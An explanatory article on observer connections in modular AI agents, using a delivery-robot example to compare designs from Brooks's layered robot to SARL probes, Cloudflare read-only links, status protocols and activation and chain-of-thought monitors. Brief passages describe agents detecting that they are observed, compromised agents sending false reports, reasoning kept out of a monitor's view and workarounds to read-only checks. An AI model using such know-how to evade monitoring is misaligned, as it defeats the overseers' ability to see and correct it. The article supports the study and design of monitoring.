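# Observer connections that read internal state in modular AI agents

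## What an observer connection is

An observer connection is a link inside an AI agent that lets one component read the internal state of another but not write to it. An agent here is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as driving a robot's wheels or running searches and editing files on a computer. Many agents are modular, meaning their designers divided the work among parts that run more or less separately and exchange data. Engineers add observer connections to find out why such an agent misbehaves, or to catch a harmful action before it happens.

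### A delivery robot and its parts

A robot that carries parcels around an office building might have four parts. The planner holds the current goal, "parcel to room 214", and a plan, which is the list of steps that should get the parcel there. The memory stores the map, past deliveries and the corridors that were blocked last time. The actor turns the next step of the plan into motor commands. The observer reads the planner's current goal and plan.

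Each of these is a component: a part of the agent with its own state and a defined way of exchanging data with the other parts. A component's internal state is everything it holds that affects what it does next. For the planner, this includes the goal and the plan, as well as the reserve routes, the estimated cost of each, the queue of waiting parcels and the battery level at which the planner abandons its plan and heads for the charging dock. An observer that reads only the goal field will get "room 214" until the planner switches its goal to the dock.

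Even that much access is hard to get on real robots. Many run on ROS, the Robot Operating System, which splits software into separate programs called nodes. According to *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024), the internal states of nodes are typically hidden and hard to reach, which makes unexpected behaviour difficult to diagnose. The paper distinguishes observability, which improves when a node's state is exposed, from controllability, which improves when there is a way to start, stop or roll back the node.

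The second benefit needs a control connection, a link through which one component changes another's state, inputs or outputs. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) distinguish monitoring from control in human memory by the direction in which information flows, and compare the two to listening to a telephone handset and speaking into it. Control alone returns no information, so a system needs both to steer well. They also describe a "spylike mechanism" that has information about a system but no power over it. The delivery robot's observer is such a mechanism. If it also had a link that could halt the motors, it would have an observer connection to the planner and a control connection to the actor.

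Classifying connections is safer than classifying components, because one component can both observe an agent and modify it. In *Separating Agent-Functioning and Inter-Agent Coordination by Activated Modules* (2010), a single module registers for events in the surrounding agent's reasoning and can also modify that agent's goals and beliefs.

Links also vary in how strictly they forbid writing. *Readonly connections* documents a current example in agent-building software from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. A client with a read-only connection receives every update of the agent's state but cannot change that state directly. However, the block applies only inside the function that writes state, so the client can still run other functions open to it, including any work they do before trying to write. The agent's code can also make the connection writable later with a single call.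 Suppose the delivery robot's observer cannot edit the plan but can request an arrival time, and each request makes the planner recompute its routes. If the recomputation can alter the plan, the observer has a control connection, even if it is labeled read-only.

### Messages, logs and watching from outside

The planner could send the observer a message such as "going to room 214, arriving in four minutes." A message contains only what the sending code puts into it. If a programmer wrote that code to send the goal and the arrival time, no message will include the charging dock. If the goal changes and no new message is sent, the observer still has the old goal.

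*Specifying Agent Observable Behaviour* (Viroli and Omicini, 2002) formally models an agent as an observable core and an internal machinery. "Coordinators" act on the core by sending it messages, and "observers" receive the messages that the core sends out. The model includes the machinery only through its effects on the core, because an agent's internal events and its communication are only loosely coupled. For example, an agent that receives a request may ignore it. This loose coupling also makes a message a poor substitute for a reading of the agent's state.

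Many status systems also work by message. Under the *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for groups of agents, a server collects reports on each agent's condition, and observers read the server without contacting the agent. This is convenient, but the observers' information is only as accurate as the reports. Even honest reports can be far off, at least in people. Nelson and Narens recount an experiment in which students had to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, and then recalled 49% of the items.

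A log is a record that a component writes as it runs, usually for someone to read later. Like a message, it contains only what the component was programmed to include. The planner's log contains the line "route recomputed, 14:02" because a programmer put a logging statement at that point, but it contains nothing about the two routes the planner rejected. An observer connection can read a field that nobody chose to log, while its value still matters, but it leaves no history unless the observer stores what it reads.

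Someone standing in the corridor has no message or log, only the robot's movements. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) formalizes this situation. A human observer has a list of the robot's possible goals but doesn't know which is the true one, and receives observations that the robot's actions produce as a side effect. Several combinations of action and resulting state can produce the same observation, so the observer can only narrow down the possibilities. If room 214 and the charging dock lie along the same corridor, a left turn fits both. The robot can also take the observer's beliefs into account when it plans, and so shape them. In work on "legible" motion, the robot moves in a way that makes its goal easy to guess. *SLOT-V* (2022) is a method for learning, from labelled examples of movement, how a human observer would like the robot to move. For the purpose of telling links apart,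 legible motion works like a message, because the robot's own software produces the signal.

*Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) describes an in-between case, an agent with a built-in observer component that has direct access to the actions of another component, the executor. The access is internal, but the observer receives a sequence of actions and states of the surroundings and has to learn the agent's goals from it, whereas in the delivery robot the observer can read the goal directly.

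### Four questions to ask of any link

An observer's position largely determines what it can read. *Observation-Driven Configuration of Complex Software Systems* (2010) sorts monitoring devices by whether they sit inside a component, on the connector between two components, or wholly outside the system, where only side effects are available. A device on the connector between the robot's planner and its actor would read each step of the plan as it passed, but not the steps still to come. Reading the whole plan requires access to the planner itself, and if that access isn't built in, somebody has to modify the planner to provide it.

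An observer can fetch a value when it needs one, or subscribe and receive each change as it occurs. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* supports both, with a snapshot followed by a stream of changes. An observer that checks the planner once a second can miss a goal that lasted half a second. A subscriber will catch it if the code that announces changes works, but that code is often part of the system being observed.

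An observed software component can detect that it is being read if something in its state or inputs differs when an observer is attached. SARL probes, objects in the agent language SARL that read a named field of an agent, are designed to prevent this. With the Cloudflare software, by contrast, the agent's code can check whether a connection is read-only and could behave differently when it is. The possibility of detection matters most for language models, which may learn from their training or their instructions that someone is monitoring them.

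An observer's reading may appear on a screen or trigger an action. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* lists uses that include alerting on-call staff and having software stop routing work to a degraded agent without human involvement. Rerouting work changes the agent's inputs, so the reading ends up affecting the agent it came from. The delivery robot has the same feedback loop if its observer finds a closed stairwell in the plan and halts the motors. The link to the planner is still read-only, but because of the observer, the planner now has to plan for a stationary robot. A claim that an observer "changes nothing" needs to specify whether it covers the link or the loop.

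### Reading a neural network

So far the goal has been a named field that any program with access can look up. If the planner is a language model, there may be no field labeled "goal", and the observer then has to interpret the state.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and computes which token should come next. The network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token and produces a new list for the layer above it.

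The network's activations, also called hidden states, are the numbers its layers compute while processing an input. They change with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. Activations are the closest thing to what the planner "holds" at a given moment, but a single activation rarely has a meaning that a person could name.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. It multiplies each activation by a separate weight, adds up the results, and predicts that the property is present if the total is high. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which measure it without influencing it. Each probe tests whether information about some factor is present at that point. For the robot, the factor might be "heading for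 the charging dock".

Such readings take little extra computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) run probes on activations from a middle layer of Google's model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The model computes those activations anyway, so only the probe adds computation, whereas having a second language model of similar ability check every exchange could double it. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system can step in before the model continues.

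A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes as it reasons, before its answer or action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor as an automated system that reads this text and flags anything suspicious. The developer's system can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or pass it on for closer review.

A model's chain of thought has features of both a log and internal state. The model writes it, as a component writes a log, but also reads it back as input for the next token. Korbak and colleagues point out that in the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, results from later layers can return to earlier ones only through the written text. A long enough chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through that text. Anyone who reads it is reading part of the model's working memory, but some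 reasoning can stay in the activations without being written down.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) makes the comparison exact. A chain-of-thought monitor has the input and the written reasoning, while an activation monitor also has the activations. The activation monitor's advantage depends on how much information the activations contain, beyond the text, about the property being monitored. This result applies to ideal monitors, which make the best possible use of what they receive. A real probe may extract much less from the same activations.

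Monitors of both kinds commonly produce a score, and researchers often grade them by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases in which the alarm goes off. It is defined only after someone chooses a threshold, the score at which the alarm should sound. A lower threshold catches more of the real cases but also raises more false alarms.

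*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) explains that a good AUROC does not guarantee a usable alarm. AUROC averages over all pairs of cases and involves no threshold, so it gives little information about the few highest-scoring harmless cases, which cause the false alarms. A false alarm also becomes more likely when a monitor checks an agent repeatedly during one task. If each reading has a 5% false-positive rate and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* readings is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 23% for five readings, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. At twenty readings a trip, the delivery robot's observer would interrupt most of its harmless deliveries. Successive readings of one plan are probably similar, which would lower these chances. Without any assumption about how the readings depend on each other, the chance for ten readings could be anywhere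 from 5% to 50%.

### Names for the same device

"Observer connection" is a descriptive phrase rather than an established term. In the literature and in software manuals, the device is called a probe, a monitoring link, a read-only connection, a transparency feed or, for neural networks, an activation monitor. A transparency feed is a live stream of an agent's internal decisions and state, sent out for inspection. *The cognitive companion* (2026) adds the term "companion", and one version of its companion reads a model's hidden states as the model runs.

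The word "probe" causes the most confusion. In SARL it means a software object that fetches a value, and in machine learning it means a trained classifier that makes a prediction. In formal verification, the mathematical checking of software designs, a probe reacts to an event without taking part in it. *Automating the Verification of Realtime Observers using Probes and the Modal mu-calculus* (2015) uses the term in this last sense.

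The term "observer" is nearly as ambiguous. In AG2, a framework for building language model agents, an observer is code that subscribes to events. One built-in observer issues a warning when an agent repeats a tool call with the same arguments too many times in a row. It relies on the agent's actions and does not read internal state.

### What the evidence has to settle

The first question about any observer connection is whether it has noninterference, meaning that reading leaves the observed component unchanged, so the planner runs exactly as it would without the observer. Read-only access does not guarantee this, as the arrival-time requests showed.

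An accurate reading also may not reveal the component's reasoning. An observer can have an exact copy of "room 214" and the route to it without any indication of why the planner chose them. If the planner fills in the plan field for display while the actor takes its steps from somewhere else, even an accurate reading of that field won't show the plan the actor is following.

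## How agent architectures have provided for inspection

Agent designers have dealt with both problems since at least the 1980s. Their designs differ mainly in how much of a component they expose and in what stops an observer from writing to it. A working design is evidence that an observer connection can be built, but an experiment is needed to determine whether it helps anyone.

### Reading and overriding in a layered robot

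Mobile robots of the early 1980s typically passed information along a chain, from sensing to mapping to planning to motor control. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) divided the work by behaviour instead. Layer 0 keeps the robot from touching anything, layer 1 makes it wander, and layer 2 sends it towards distant places that look reachable. Brooks debugged each layer before adding the next and made it a rule never to alter a finished layer. A new layer therefore had to get what it needed from the layers below without any change to their code.

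Each layer consists of modules, small machines that hold a few variables and send messages along wires. The modules share no memory. One output can feed several inputs, so a higher layer reads from a lower one by adding a destination to a wire. For example, the layer 0 module Feelforce treats every obstacle the sonar detects as a force pushing the robot away, and adds up the forces. Layer 0 uses the total to make the robot flee. The layer 1 module Avoid receives the same total and combines it with the direction in which the robot was wandering. Brooks's notation for this link is a single line:

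`(defwire 1 (feelforce force) (avoid force))`

The wires carry no acknowledgements, so Feelforce gets nothing back from Avoid and runs the same whether or not Avoid is listening.

Changing a lower layer takes a separate wire. A suppressing wire ends at a module's input, where it blocks the usual messages for a set time and substitutes its own. An inhibiting wire ends at an output and discards whatever the module sends. A wire can also reset a module to its starting state. Avoid has a suppressing wire to Turn, the layer 0 module that steers:

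`(defwire 1 (avoid command) ((suppress (turn command) 20.0)))`

An engineer can find every place where one layer overrides another by reading the wiring list. That is harder in software where any part of the program can write to any variable.

The scheme's weakness is that a wire carries only what a module sends. Avoid stores the force it has calculated in a variable called `resultforce`, which no wire reaches. Layer 2 can find out whether Turn is busy only because Turn sends a "busy" message on an additional output line. If a later layer needed a value that Turn did not already send, someone would have to change Turn, which Brooks's rule forbids. So the designer of a layer has to anticipate which values later layers will need, and those layers receive something closer to a message than to internal state.

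A reading that carries little information can still be useful. A sonar error sometimes made Brooks's robot choose a goal behind a wall. The robot drove forward until the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled out. Avoid disregards trivial movements, so it issued no heading and the robot stood still. Whenlook, a layer 2 module that monitors the busy signal, then detected that the robot had been idle for a few seconds and started a search for another corridor. Whenlook had no information about the wall, and a robot resting in an open room would have produced the same signal, but a new search was a sensible response in either case.

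Brooks ran the system in simulation and on a physical robot, which spent a few hours wandering around a laboratory and a machine room. The runs show that a layer can read from and override the layers below while they keep working. He did not compare the robot with one whose layers could not read each other, so the runs don't measure what the reading contributed.

### Watching in order to intervene

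In *B-Brains*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagines a brain divided into two parts. The A-brain senses and acts on the outside world. The B-brain is connected only to the A-brain, whose activity it can both "see" and influence. For example, B makes A stop when A keeps repeating itself, and pushes A to take a higher-level view when A is lost in details.

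B can do this without knowing what A's activities are about. Minsky compares it to a management consultant, who can assess a client's strategy without mastering the client's profession. Such an observer is relatively easy to design, since it is simpler to detect that A is repeating itself than that A has the wrong goal. But it will also make mistakes. In Minsky's example, a person is adding up a long column of numbers, and their B-brain mistakes the work for a loop and interferes. The observer in AG2 that warns about repeated tool calls can make the same error, though a warning does less harm than an interruption. Minsky also thought the whole system might become unstable if A and B watched each other too closely.

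Minsky proposed the B-brain in a book and left open many details that a program based on it would have had to settle. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) reports few attempts to implement much of the theory, in part because Minsky presented it in fragments and at several levels of detail. *Computing commonsense* (Singh, Minsky and Eslick, 2004) describes a later effort, an architecture then in development at the MIT Media Lab, with a very large number of small programs arranged in six layers. Programs called critics look for problems in the layers beneath them and trigger a switch to another way of thinking. At the time, many of the critics existed only as English sentences.

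The architecture addresses when the observer gets its information, a detail missing from the B-brain. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a robot plans a route past Robbie, a talkative robot, and a separate set of social rules predicts a delay. If the route planner shares its state only after choosing a path, the critic can't flag the problem until the planner has already spent time exploring routes it will have to abandon. If the planner shares every change as it happens, the critic can flag the problem sooner, but the system has to process many more updates. The design makes this timing adjustable.

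Research on metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning, separates monitoring and control, which the B-brain combines. Nelson and Narens's model of human memory has an "object-level", which does the remembering, and a "meta-level". Monitoring carries information from the object-level to the meta-level, and control runs in the opposite direction. The meta-level contains a model of the object-level, which monitoring keeps up to date, but the object-level has no model of the meta-level. If two components monitor and control each other equally, neither counts as the meta-level.

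The model also allows for monitoring that is wrong. Nelson and Narens treat a person's introspection as an instrument, like a telescope, whose distortions need measuring. It can miss things that are there and add things that are not. One distortion comes from reading a copy. To judge whether she will remember a fact, a student has to bring it into short-term memory. If she has just studied the fact, it is still there, and her judgment may not predict well whether she will recall it in next week's exam. Preliminary experiments suggested that judgments are more accurate after a short delay. An observer of the delivery robot would make a similar mistake if it treated a saved copy of the planner's goal as the current one.

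Cox and Raja (2008), in *Metareasoning*, apply the same two arrows, monitoring and control, to AI. In their model, an agent acts at the ground level, reasons about how to act at the object level, and reasons about that reasoning at the meta-level. Their standard case of control is a planner that always has a usable plan and can keep improving it, so the meta-level has to decide whether a better plan is worth the wait. Monitoring has received less study. According to Cox and Raja, researchers can treat the two arrows independently, but most systems combine them.

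One example of monitoring is Meta-AQUA, a program that explains unusual events in stories. It records its decisions in a trace as it works. When an explanation fails, the program passes the trace and its current understanding of the story to a learning component. That component identifies why the reasoning failed, generates goals for what to learn next, and sends them back to the part that reads stories.

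A trace like this holds much more than a snapshot of a field. In the delivery robot, it would hold "room 214" and the sequence of decisions that led the planner to it. But the reasoning component writes the trace, so the trace has the same gaps as any log. The return path also makes Meta-AQUA more than an observer, because without it the program could diagnose its failures but not learn from them.

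### An observable core around hidden machinery

Nobody can supply a full trace for some agents, whose code may be old and poorly understood or may belong to another company. Viroli and Omicini wanted to describe such agents precisely with a "grey-box" model, which specifies the observable core in full and leaves the internal workings hidden. A "white-box" model would specify everything inside the agent, which is often impossible. A "black-box" model would list only the possible sequences of inputs and outputs, which suits agents poorly because their responses depend on decisions they make themselves.

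The core has two parts. The place is the part of the agent's status that affects its observable behaviour, and the configuration keeps track of the interactions the agent is handling. The core does not change until one of two things happens:

- A coordinator outside the agent sends a message, called a conditioning, which changes the configuration.
- The hidden machinery makes a spontaneous move, which changes the place.

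The core then calculates its response. Suppose a conditioning *cnd* arrives while the place is *p*, and changes the configuration to *c′*. A relation called ρ gives the possible responses:

(*p*, *c′*, *cnd*) → (*pu*, *cu*, *mnf*)

Here *pu* is an update to the place, *cu* is an update to the configuration, and *mnf* is the set of messages the agent sends to its observers. A second relation, π, does the same for a spontaneous move *spn*, starting from the changed place *p′* and the existing configuration *c*:

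(*p′*, *c*, *spn*) → (*pu*, *cu*, *mnf*)

Because ρ and π are relations rather than functions, the same state and event can have more than one permitted response, which allows the model to represent agents that ignore requests.

Viroli and Omicini illustrate the model with an agent that collects information. Its place holds a table of answers it already has and a slot for a question it is about to ask another agent. When the machinery selects a question, a spontaneous move puts it in the slot, and the core can then send it. An observer that receives the message learns what the agent asked and whom, but not why, because the reason stays in the machinery.

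A core that isn't changing is also hard to interpret in this model. If the delivery robot's planner spends a minute comparing the corridor with the charging dock, its core may not change during that minute. Viroli and Omicini call this state "equilibrium" and point out that the agent may still be active in ways its surroundings can't perceive. A grey-box observer could not tell a planner that is still working from one that has crashed.

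The observers in this model receive messages rather than using an observer connection. But the model specifies those messages exactly, so an engineer can work out which changes in the core will reach an observer.

### A description that other agents can read

Software agents have no physical body for other agents to watch. Costa and Botelho (2014), in *Learning by Observation of Agent Software Images*, therefore give them a "software image", a description that other agents can consult. Its static part lists the agent's sensors, its visible attributes, the actions it can take and the actuators that carry them out. Its dynamic part shows the action the agent is executing, along with the sensor readings and visible attribute values from just before that action. The software image also keeps a limited history, so an observer that arrives late can catch up.

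Costa and Botelho define observation as the observing agent reading this description "without a direct intervention of the observed agent", so the observed agent does not have to answer questions.

They built the image so that apprentice agents could learn from experts, and they give good reasons for reading actions directly instead of inferring them from their effects. Some actions, such as sending a message to another agent, may leave no visible effect. Different actions can also have the same effect. For example, a series of additions and a single multiplication can produce the same number, and an apprentice that has only the number can't tell which method to copy.

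Costa and Botelho tested the apprentices in two scenarios. In the first, the apprentices learned the task even though most of the expert's actions had no visible effects. The second was the mountain car problem, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to build up momentum to get over a hill. The apprentices learned faster than a reinforcement learning program, which improves by trial and error, and they reached the goal in fewer actions. The comparison somewhat favors the apprentices, since they had an expert to copy.

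The tests show that one program can read and use another's image, but using it for oversight would be harder. The experts in these tests performed only actions that belonged to the task, so the apprentices never had to decide which actions mattered. The image also pairs conditions with actions and leaves out the reasoning in between. An observer of the delivery robot might read "corridor blocked, turned left" without learning whether the robot turned left to find another way to room 214 or to recharge.

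### Reading a named field in code

SARL's probes are more direct. A probe reads a field, a named value that a programmer has declared in an agent or one of its parts. The documentation gives the example of a field called `emergency`, which holds a whole number.

The observer needs an address for the field. The address consists of the word `agent:`, the agent's identifier, a `#` and the name of the field. The observer passes this to the probe service, part of the software that runs the agents, together with the type of value it expects and a label for the probe. With the long identifier shortened, the call looks like this:

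`probeService.probe("agent:a7fb…#emergency", typeof(Integer), "My Probe")`

The service returns a probe object, and the observer can call its `getValue` function at any time to read the number. The documentation's example does this in an endless loop, with a remark that this is not the most efficient way to use a probe. The observer can instead register a listener through `addProbeListener`, and the probe then calls the observer's `probeValueChanged` function each time the value changes. The `isInvalid` function indicates whether the value in the probe may no longer match the field.

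For the delivery robot, an observer would attach a probe to the planner's `goal` field and register a listener. It would then be notified when the goal changed from "room 214" to the charging dock, even if the planner's programmer had never written code to report the change. None of the earlier designs offers this. However, the method works only for declared fields, because a value that exists briefly inside a calculation, such as the cost of a rejected route, has no address to which a probe could attach.

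According to the documentation, SARL probes are not intrusive, and an observed agent has no knowledge of whether it is being observed. Each probe is supposed to act as a filter that only lets the observer get data. Several other statements on the same page weaken this claim.

A probe's `setValue` function forces the observed field to take a value the caller chooses. A component that holds a probe on the planner's goal can therefore replace "room 214" with any other room, so it has a control connection even if it never calls the function. The documentation recommends caution because using `setValue` breaks the agent's autonomy.

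The probe service has a `sync` function that makes every probe it manages write new values into the observed fields and then read the latest ones. As documented, an observer that called `sync` just to get fresh readings would also apply any change that another component had prepared through its own probe.

The third weakness is that SARL does not yet support access rights, which in principle should let an agent specify which parts of itself are observable. The planner's programmer cannot declare that others may read `goal` but not set it.

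None of this means that calling `getValue` alters the agent. A team that wanted a stricter link could give its observers a small wrapper object that offers only `getValue` and the listeners. Access rights could both help and hinder oversight, because an agent that can protect a field from tampering could also hide the field that its overseers most need to read. The documentation gives no measurements to support the claim that probes are not intrusive, so the claim is best read as a statement of the designers' intent.

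### Refusing writes and withholding content

Cloudflare's software has the permission check that SARL lacks. When a client connects to an agent, the framework calls a function named `shouldConnectionBeReadonly` to decide whether that client is read-only. By default, every client can write. If a read-only client tries to change the agent's state, the framework rejects the change and returns an error. A SARL probe is read-only only if the observer chooses not to call `setValue`.

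Cloudflare's sample code shows how easily a developer can leave a way around the read-only check. The sample agent holds a text document and offers clients two functions. `edit` changes the text and fails for a read-only client, and `promote` makes the caller's connection writable. Since `promote` doesn't change the agent's state, a read-only client could call it and then `edit`.

The sample is meant to demonstrate the functions, and a real product would presumably restrict who can call `promote`. Cloudflare tells developers to check a user's identity before passing a request to the agent, and warns them not to rely on a setting in the web address to decide who may write. An auditor would still have to check every function a client can call to establish that the client cannot write.

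The *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* gives observers no access to the agent at all. Version 0.1, which Gosmar and colleagues published in October 2026, is a proposal that no standards body has endorsed. The reports on its status server cover five aspects of an agent:

- lifecycle, such as idle, busy or offline
- health, such as degraded or out of budget
- the progress of each task
- the agent's turn to speak in a conversation with other agents
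- governance, such as whether somebody has quarantined it

Observers never receive prompts, answers or user data, because the designers did not want a second copy of sensitive material on the server. They still require observers to be authorised, because an attacker could use knowledge of which systems exist and when they fail.

This makes the protocol much more suitable for running a large group of agents than for understanding any one of them. The delivery robot would report that it was busy, healthy and working on a task. All three reports could stay the same even if its planner changed the destination from room 214 to the charging dock. The Instinct planner's transparency feed, by contrast, streams a robot's decisions as it makes them.

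The protocol goes beyond what agents report about themselves. Each agent declares a regular interval at which it will send a signal, or heartbeat, and the server marks it "unreachable" after 2.5 intervals without one. In one worked example, an agent with a ten-second interval sends its last heartbeat at 17:01:39 and becomes unreachable at 17:02:04. Because an agent can keep sending heartbeats after its work has stopped, the protocol also includes an optional counter, which the agent increases after each completed step. If a task is in progress and the counter does not change for too long, the server marks the agent "stalled". At least for agents that report honestly, the counter shows whether work is progressing, a question the grey-box model leaves open.

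A compromised agent could send false reports indefinitely, so the *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* lets other components report on it too. If it repeatedly fails to answer other agents, their reports of this appear next to its own report that it is healthy. A guardrail, a component that screens an agent's output, can mark the agent as quarantined, and the agent cannot remove that mark.

To reach such a verdict, however, the guardrail has to read the agent's output, which it does through another channel. The status server passes on only the verdict. Keeping content out of the feed protects privacy, but somebody still needs deeper access to the agent if the feed is to show more than whether the agent is running.

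### The designs side by side

The table compares the designs on the four questions from the first section.

| Design | What the observer can read | Fetch or receive | Can the observed component detect it? | What the reading leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks's layered robot | Messages that modules send along wires | Receives each message; a new one replaces the last | No, the wires carry no acknowledgement | Often an override of a lower layer |
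| Minsky's B-brain, from *B-Brains* | Activity inside the A-brain | Left open | Left open | Intervention in the A-brain |
| Meta-AQUA, as described by Cox and Raja | A trace of reasoning steps | Receives the trace when an explanation fails | The reasoning component records the trace itself | New learning goals for that component |
| Grey-box agent of Viroli and Omicini | Messages from the observable core | Receives messages when the core sends them | Yes, the core addresses each message to a receiver | Up to the receiver |
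| Software image of Costa and Botelho | The agent's parts, its actions and the conditions before each action | Fetches, with a limited history | The observed agent plays no direct part | The observer learns the task |
| SARL probe | Any declared field | Either | No, according to the documentation | Up to the observer, which can also set the field |
| Cloudflare read-only connection | The agent's state object | Receives every update | Yes, the agent's code can check the connection | Up to the client, which can still call other functions |
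| *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* | Status reports on a server, without content | Either | The agent knows that it reports, but need not know who reads | Display, alerts, rerouting or quarantine |

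## When reading leaves a component unchanged

The documentation for SARL calls its probes non-intrusive without giving a definition that an engineer could check. Two equations are enough to supply one. Let *s*(*t*) be everything the delivery robot's planner holds at step *t*, and *i*(*t*) the input that arrives at that step, such as a sensor reading or a new order. The planner moves to its next state by a rule *f*, and the observer computes its reading *o*(*t*) by a rule *g*:

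*s*(*t*+1) = *f*(*s*(*t*), *i*(*t*))

*o*(*t*) = *g*(*s*(*t*))

Reading is harmless if the sequence *s*(0), *s*(1), *s*(2), … is the same with *g* running as without it.

In the equations, reading never changes the planner, because *o* does not appear in the first one. Two planners that start in the same state and receive the same inputs will go through the same states, whatever *g* computes. A real robot matches the equations only if computing *g* does not write to *s* or alter the timing of steps or the inputs that arrive. The rule *f* must also stay the same, which is not guaranteed for a component that learns.

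Random draws count as inputs here. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so two runs can differ even without an observer. A fair comparison therefore gives both runs the same draws.

### A definition from computer security

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced noninterference for computers that hold secret and ordinary data side by side. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Let *w* be any history of commands, and *w* − *G* the same history with every command from group *G* deleted. Then *G* does not interfere with a user *u* if, for every *w*,

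see(*u*, *w*) = see(*u*, *w* − *G*)

For the robot, a history might be "plan, read, plan, read, read, plan". Deleting the observer's commands leaves "plan, plan, plan", and the planner has to end up in the same state after both histories. Goguen and Meseguer compare what users see rather than whole states, so here the planner's entire state stands in for what a user sees.

Information must flow from the planner to the observer, but not from the observer to the planner. A ban in both directions, which Goguen and Meseguer call isolation, would make the link useless. In their military example, a user with secret clearance may read unclassified files, but users with lower clearance may not see any effect of what she does. Goguen and Meseguer call such users "invisible", and the observer is in the same position relative to the planner.

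Nobody can test every possible history. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, presents a version of Goguen and Meseguer's "unwinding theorem", which replaces the test with three conditions on single operations. Say that two states of the whole robot look alike to the planner if the planner's own part is the same in both. The conditions are then:

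- The planner gets the same responses in any two states that look alike.
- The same operation, carried out in two states that look alike, leads to two states that look alike.
- An observer's operation leads to a state that looks the same to the planner as the one before it.

The proof compares the full history with the shortened one, one operation at a time. Both start in the same state. An observer's operation occurs only in the full history and does not change the planner's view. Every other operation occurs in both histories and keeps the planner's views in the two histories matched. The views therefore still match at the end, and the planner gets the same responses.

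An engineer can check whether the arrival-time request from the first section makes the planner recompute its routes, which would break the condition on observer operations. A less obvious case is a planner whose code reads a count of attached observers. The count lies outside the planner's own part of the state, so two states in which that part is the same can still lead to different next steps.

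The model puts commands in order but does not represent how long they take, so a planner can pass the deletion test and still run late. Goguen and Meseguer also leave out anything that users learn through channels outside the system.

### Three claims that sound alike

Somebody who says that an observer "changes nothing" could be making any of three claims:

- **No writes:** the link offers no operation that sets the planner's state.
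- **Identical run:** the planner goes through the same states as it would with no observer.
- **Identical training:** a learning process that includes the observer produces the same planner as one that does not.

A read-only link can meet the "no writes" condition but still violate the "identical run" condition, for example by locking memory that the planner needs. A permission check like Cloudflare's addresses only the "no writes" condition.

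"Identical run" can hold when "identical training" does not. Suppose an observer records the planner's activations on a hundred trips without disturbing any of them. That night, a training program penalizes every trip with a high reading and adjusts the planner's weights accordingly. Each trip went exactly as it would have without the observer, but the readings have changed the weights the planner will use the next morning.

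A planner trained without an observer can still run differently when one is attached, because the observer can halt it. A team that needs both identical training and identical runs has to establish each separately.

### Timing

Suppose the robot's control loop has 50 ms per cycle to read the sensors, update the plan and send motor commands, and the work takes 48 ms. The observer locks the planner's memory for 5 ms so that the plan cannot change during the read. If the planner needs that memory just as the lock closes, it waits the full 5 ms and the cycle finishes after 53 ms, 3 ms late. Although the observer has written nothing, the next cycle may sample the sensors later than it would have, which changes *i*(*t*), and the states can diverge from there. If the planner doesn't need the memory during the lock, there is no delay, so the fault is intermittent.

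Programmers call this the probe effect. *Design for Deterministic Monitoring of Distributed Real-Time Systems* (Thane, 2000) gives an example in which a probe hides the bug it was meant to find. Three tasks share a variable *b*. Task A should set *b* to 10 and compute 3 + *b*, but a bug makes it set *b* to 7. The other two tasks correctly set *b* to 10. When A runs slowly, another task interrupts it and overwrites the 7, so A gets the right answer, 13. When A runs at its fastest, it finishes first and gets 10. Adding a probe slows A down, so the fast case never occurs during testing. The program passes, but the wrong answer can appear again once the programmer removes the probe.

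Some components are less sensitive to being read. As Thane points out, a sequential program with the same starting state and inputs gives the same output even with intrusive probes in it. A language model that only turns a prompt into text is similar, because a short delay doesn't change what its layers compute. A delay is more likely to affect an agent built around the model, because its tool calls can time out and the web pages it reads can change while it waits.

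Receiving data can delay the sender. In 1997 the computer on the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft reset itself several times after landing. Glenn Reeves, who led the flight software team, explained the fault in a reply to Jones (1997), *What really happened on Mars?*. A high-priority task distributed instrument data to other tasks and had to finish within each 125 ms cycle. The weather task received its data through a message queue, and it briefly took a lock while preparing to wait for messages. The resets happened when medium-priority tasks interrupted the weather task before it had released the lock. The distribution task then couldn't get the same lock, which it needed to deliver new weather data, and missed its deadline. The software reset the computer in response, which pushed the rest of that day's activities to the next day.

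An observer that takes a lock can cause the same fault as the weather task did, even though the weather task was not reading another task's internal state. The team fixed the fault with a setting that temporarily gives the lock holder the priority of whichever task is waiting for the lock. Reeves adds in his published account, *Priority Inversion*, that the fault appeared only when weather readings coincided with a heavy load from other tasks. The team had seen it before landing but couldn't reproduce it. Identical runs on a lightly loaded test bench are therefore weak evidence that runs will also be identical under heavy load.

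### Reading without a delay

Most other tasks on Pathfinder read from a double buffer, which usually has two areas of memory. The writer fills one while readers use the other, and then they swap. The delivery robot's planner could similarly copy its goal and plan into a spare area at the end of each cycle. If copying takes 1 ms, the cycle takes 49 ms and meets its deadline, and the observer can spend any amount of time reading the copy. This adds 1 ms to each cycle and uses some memory, and the readings can be about 50 ms old. Copying everything would take more time and memory, especially for a neural network with millions of activations.

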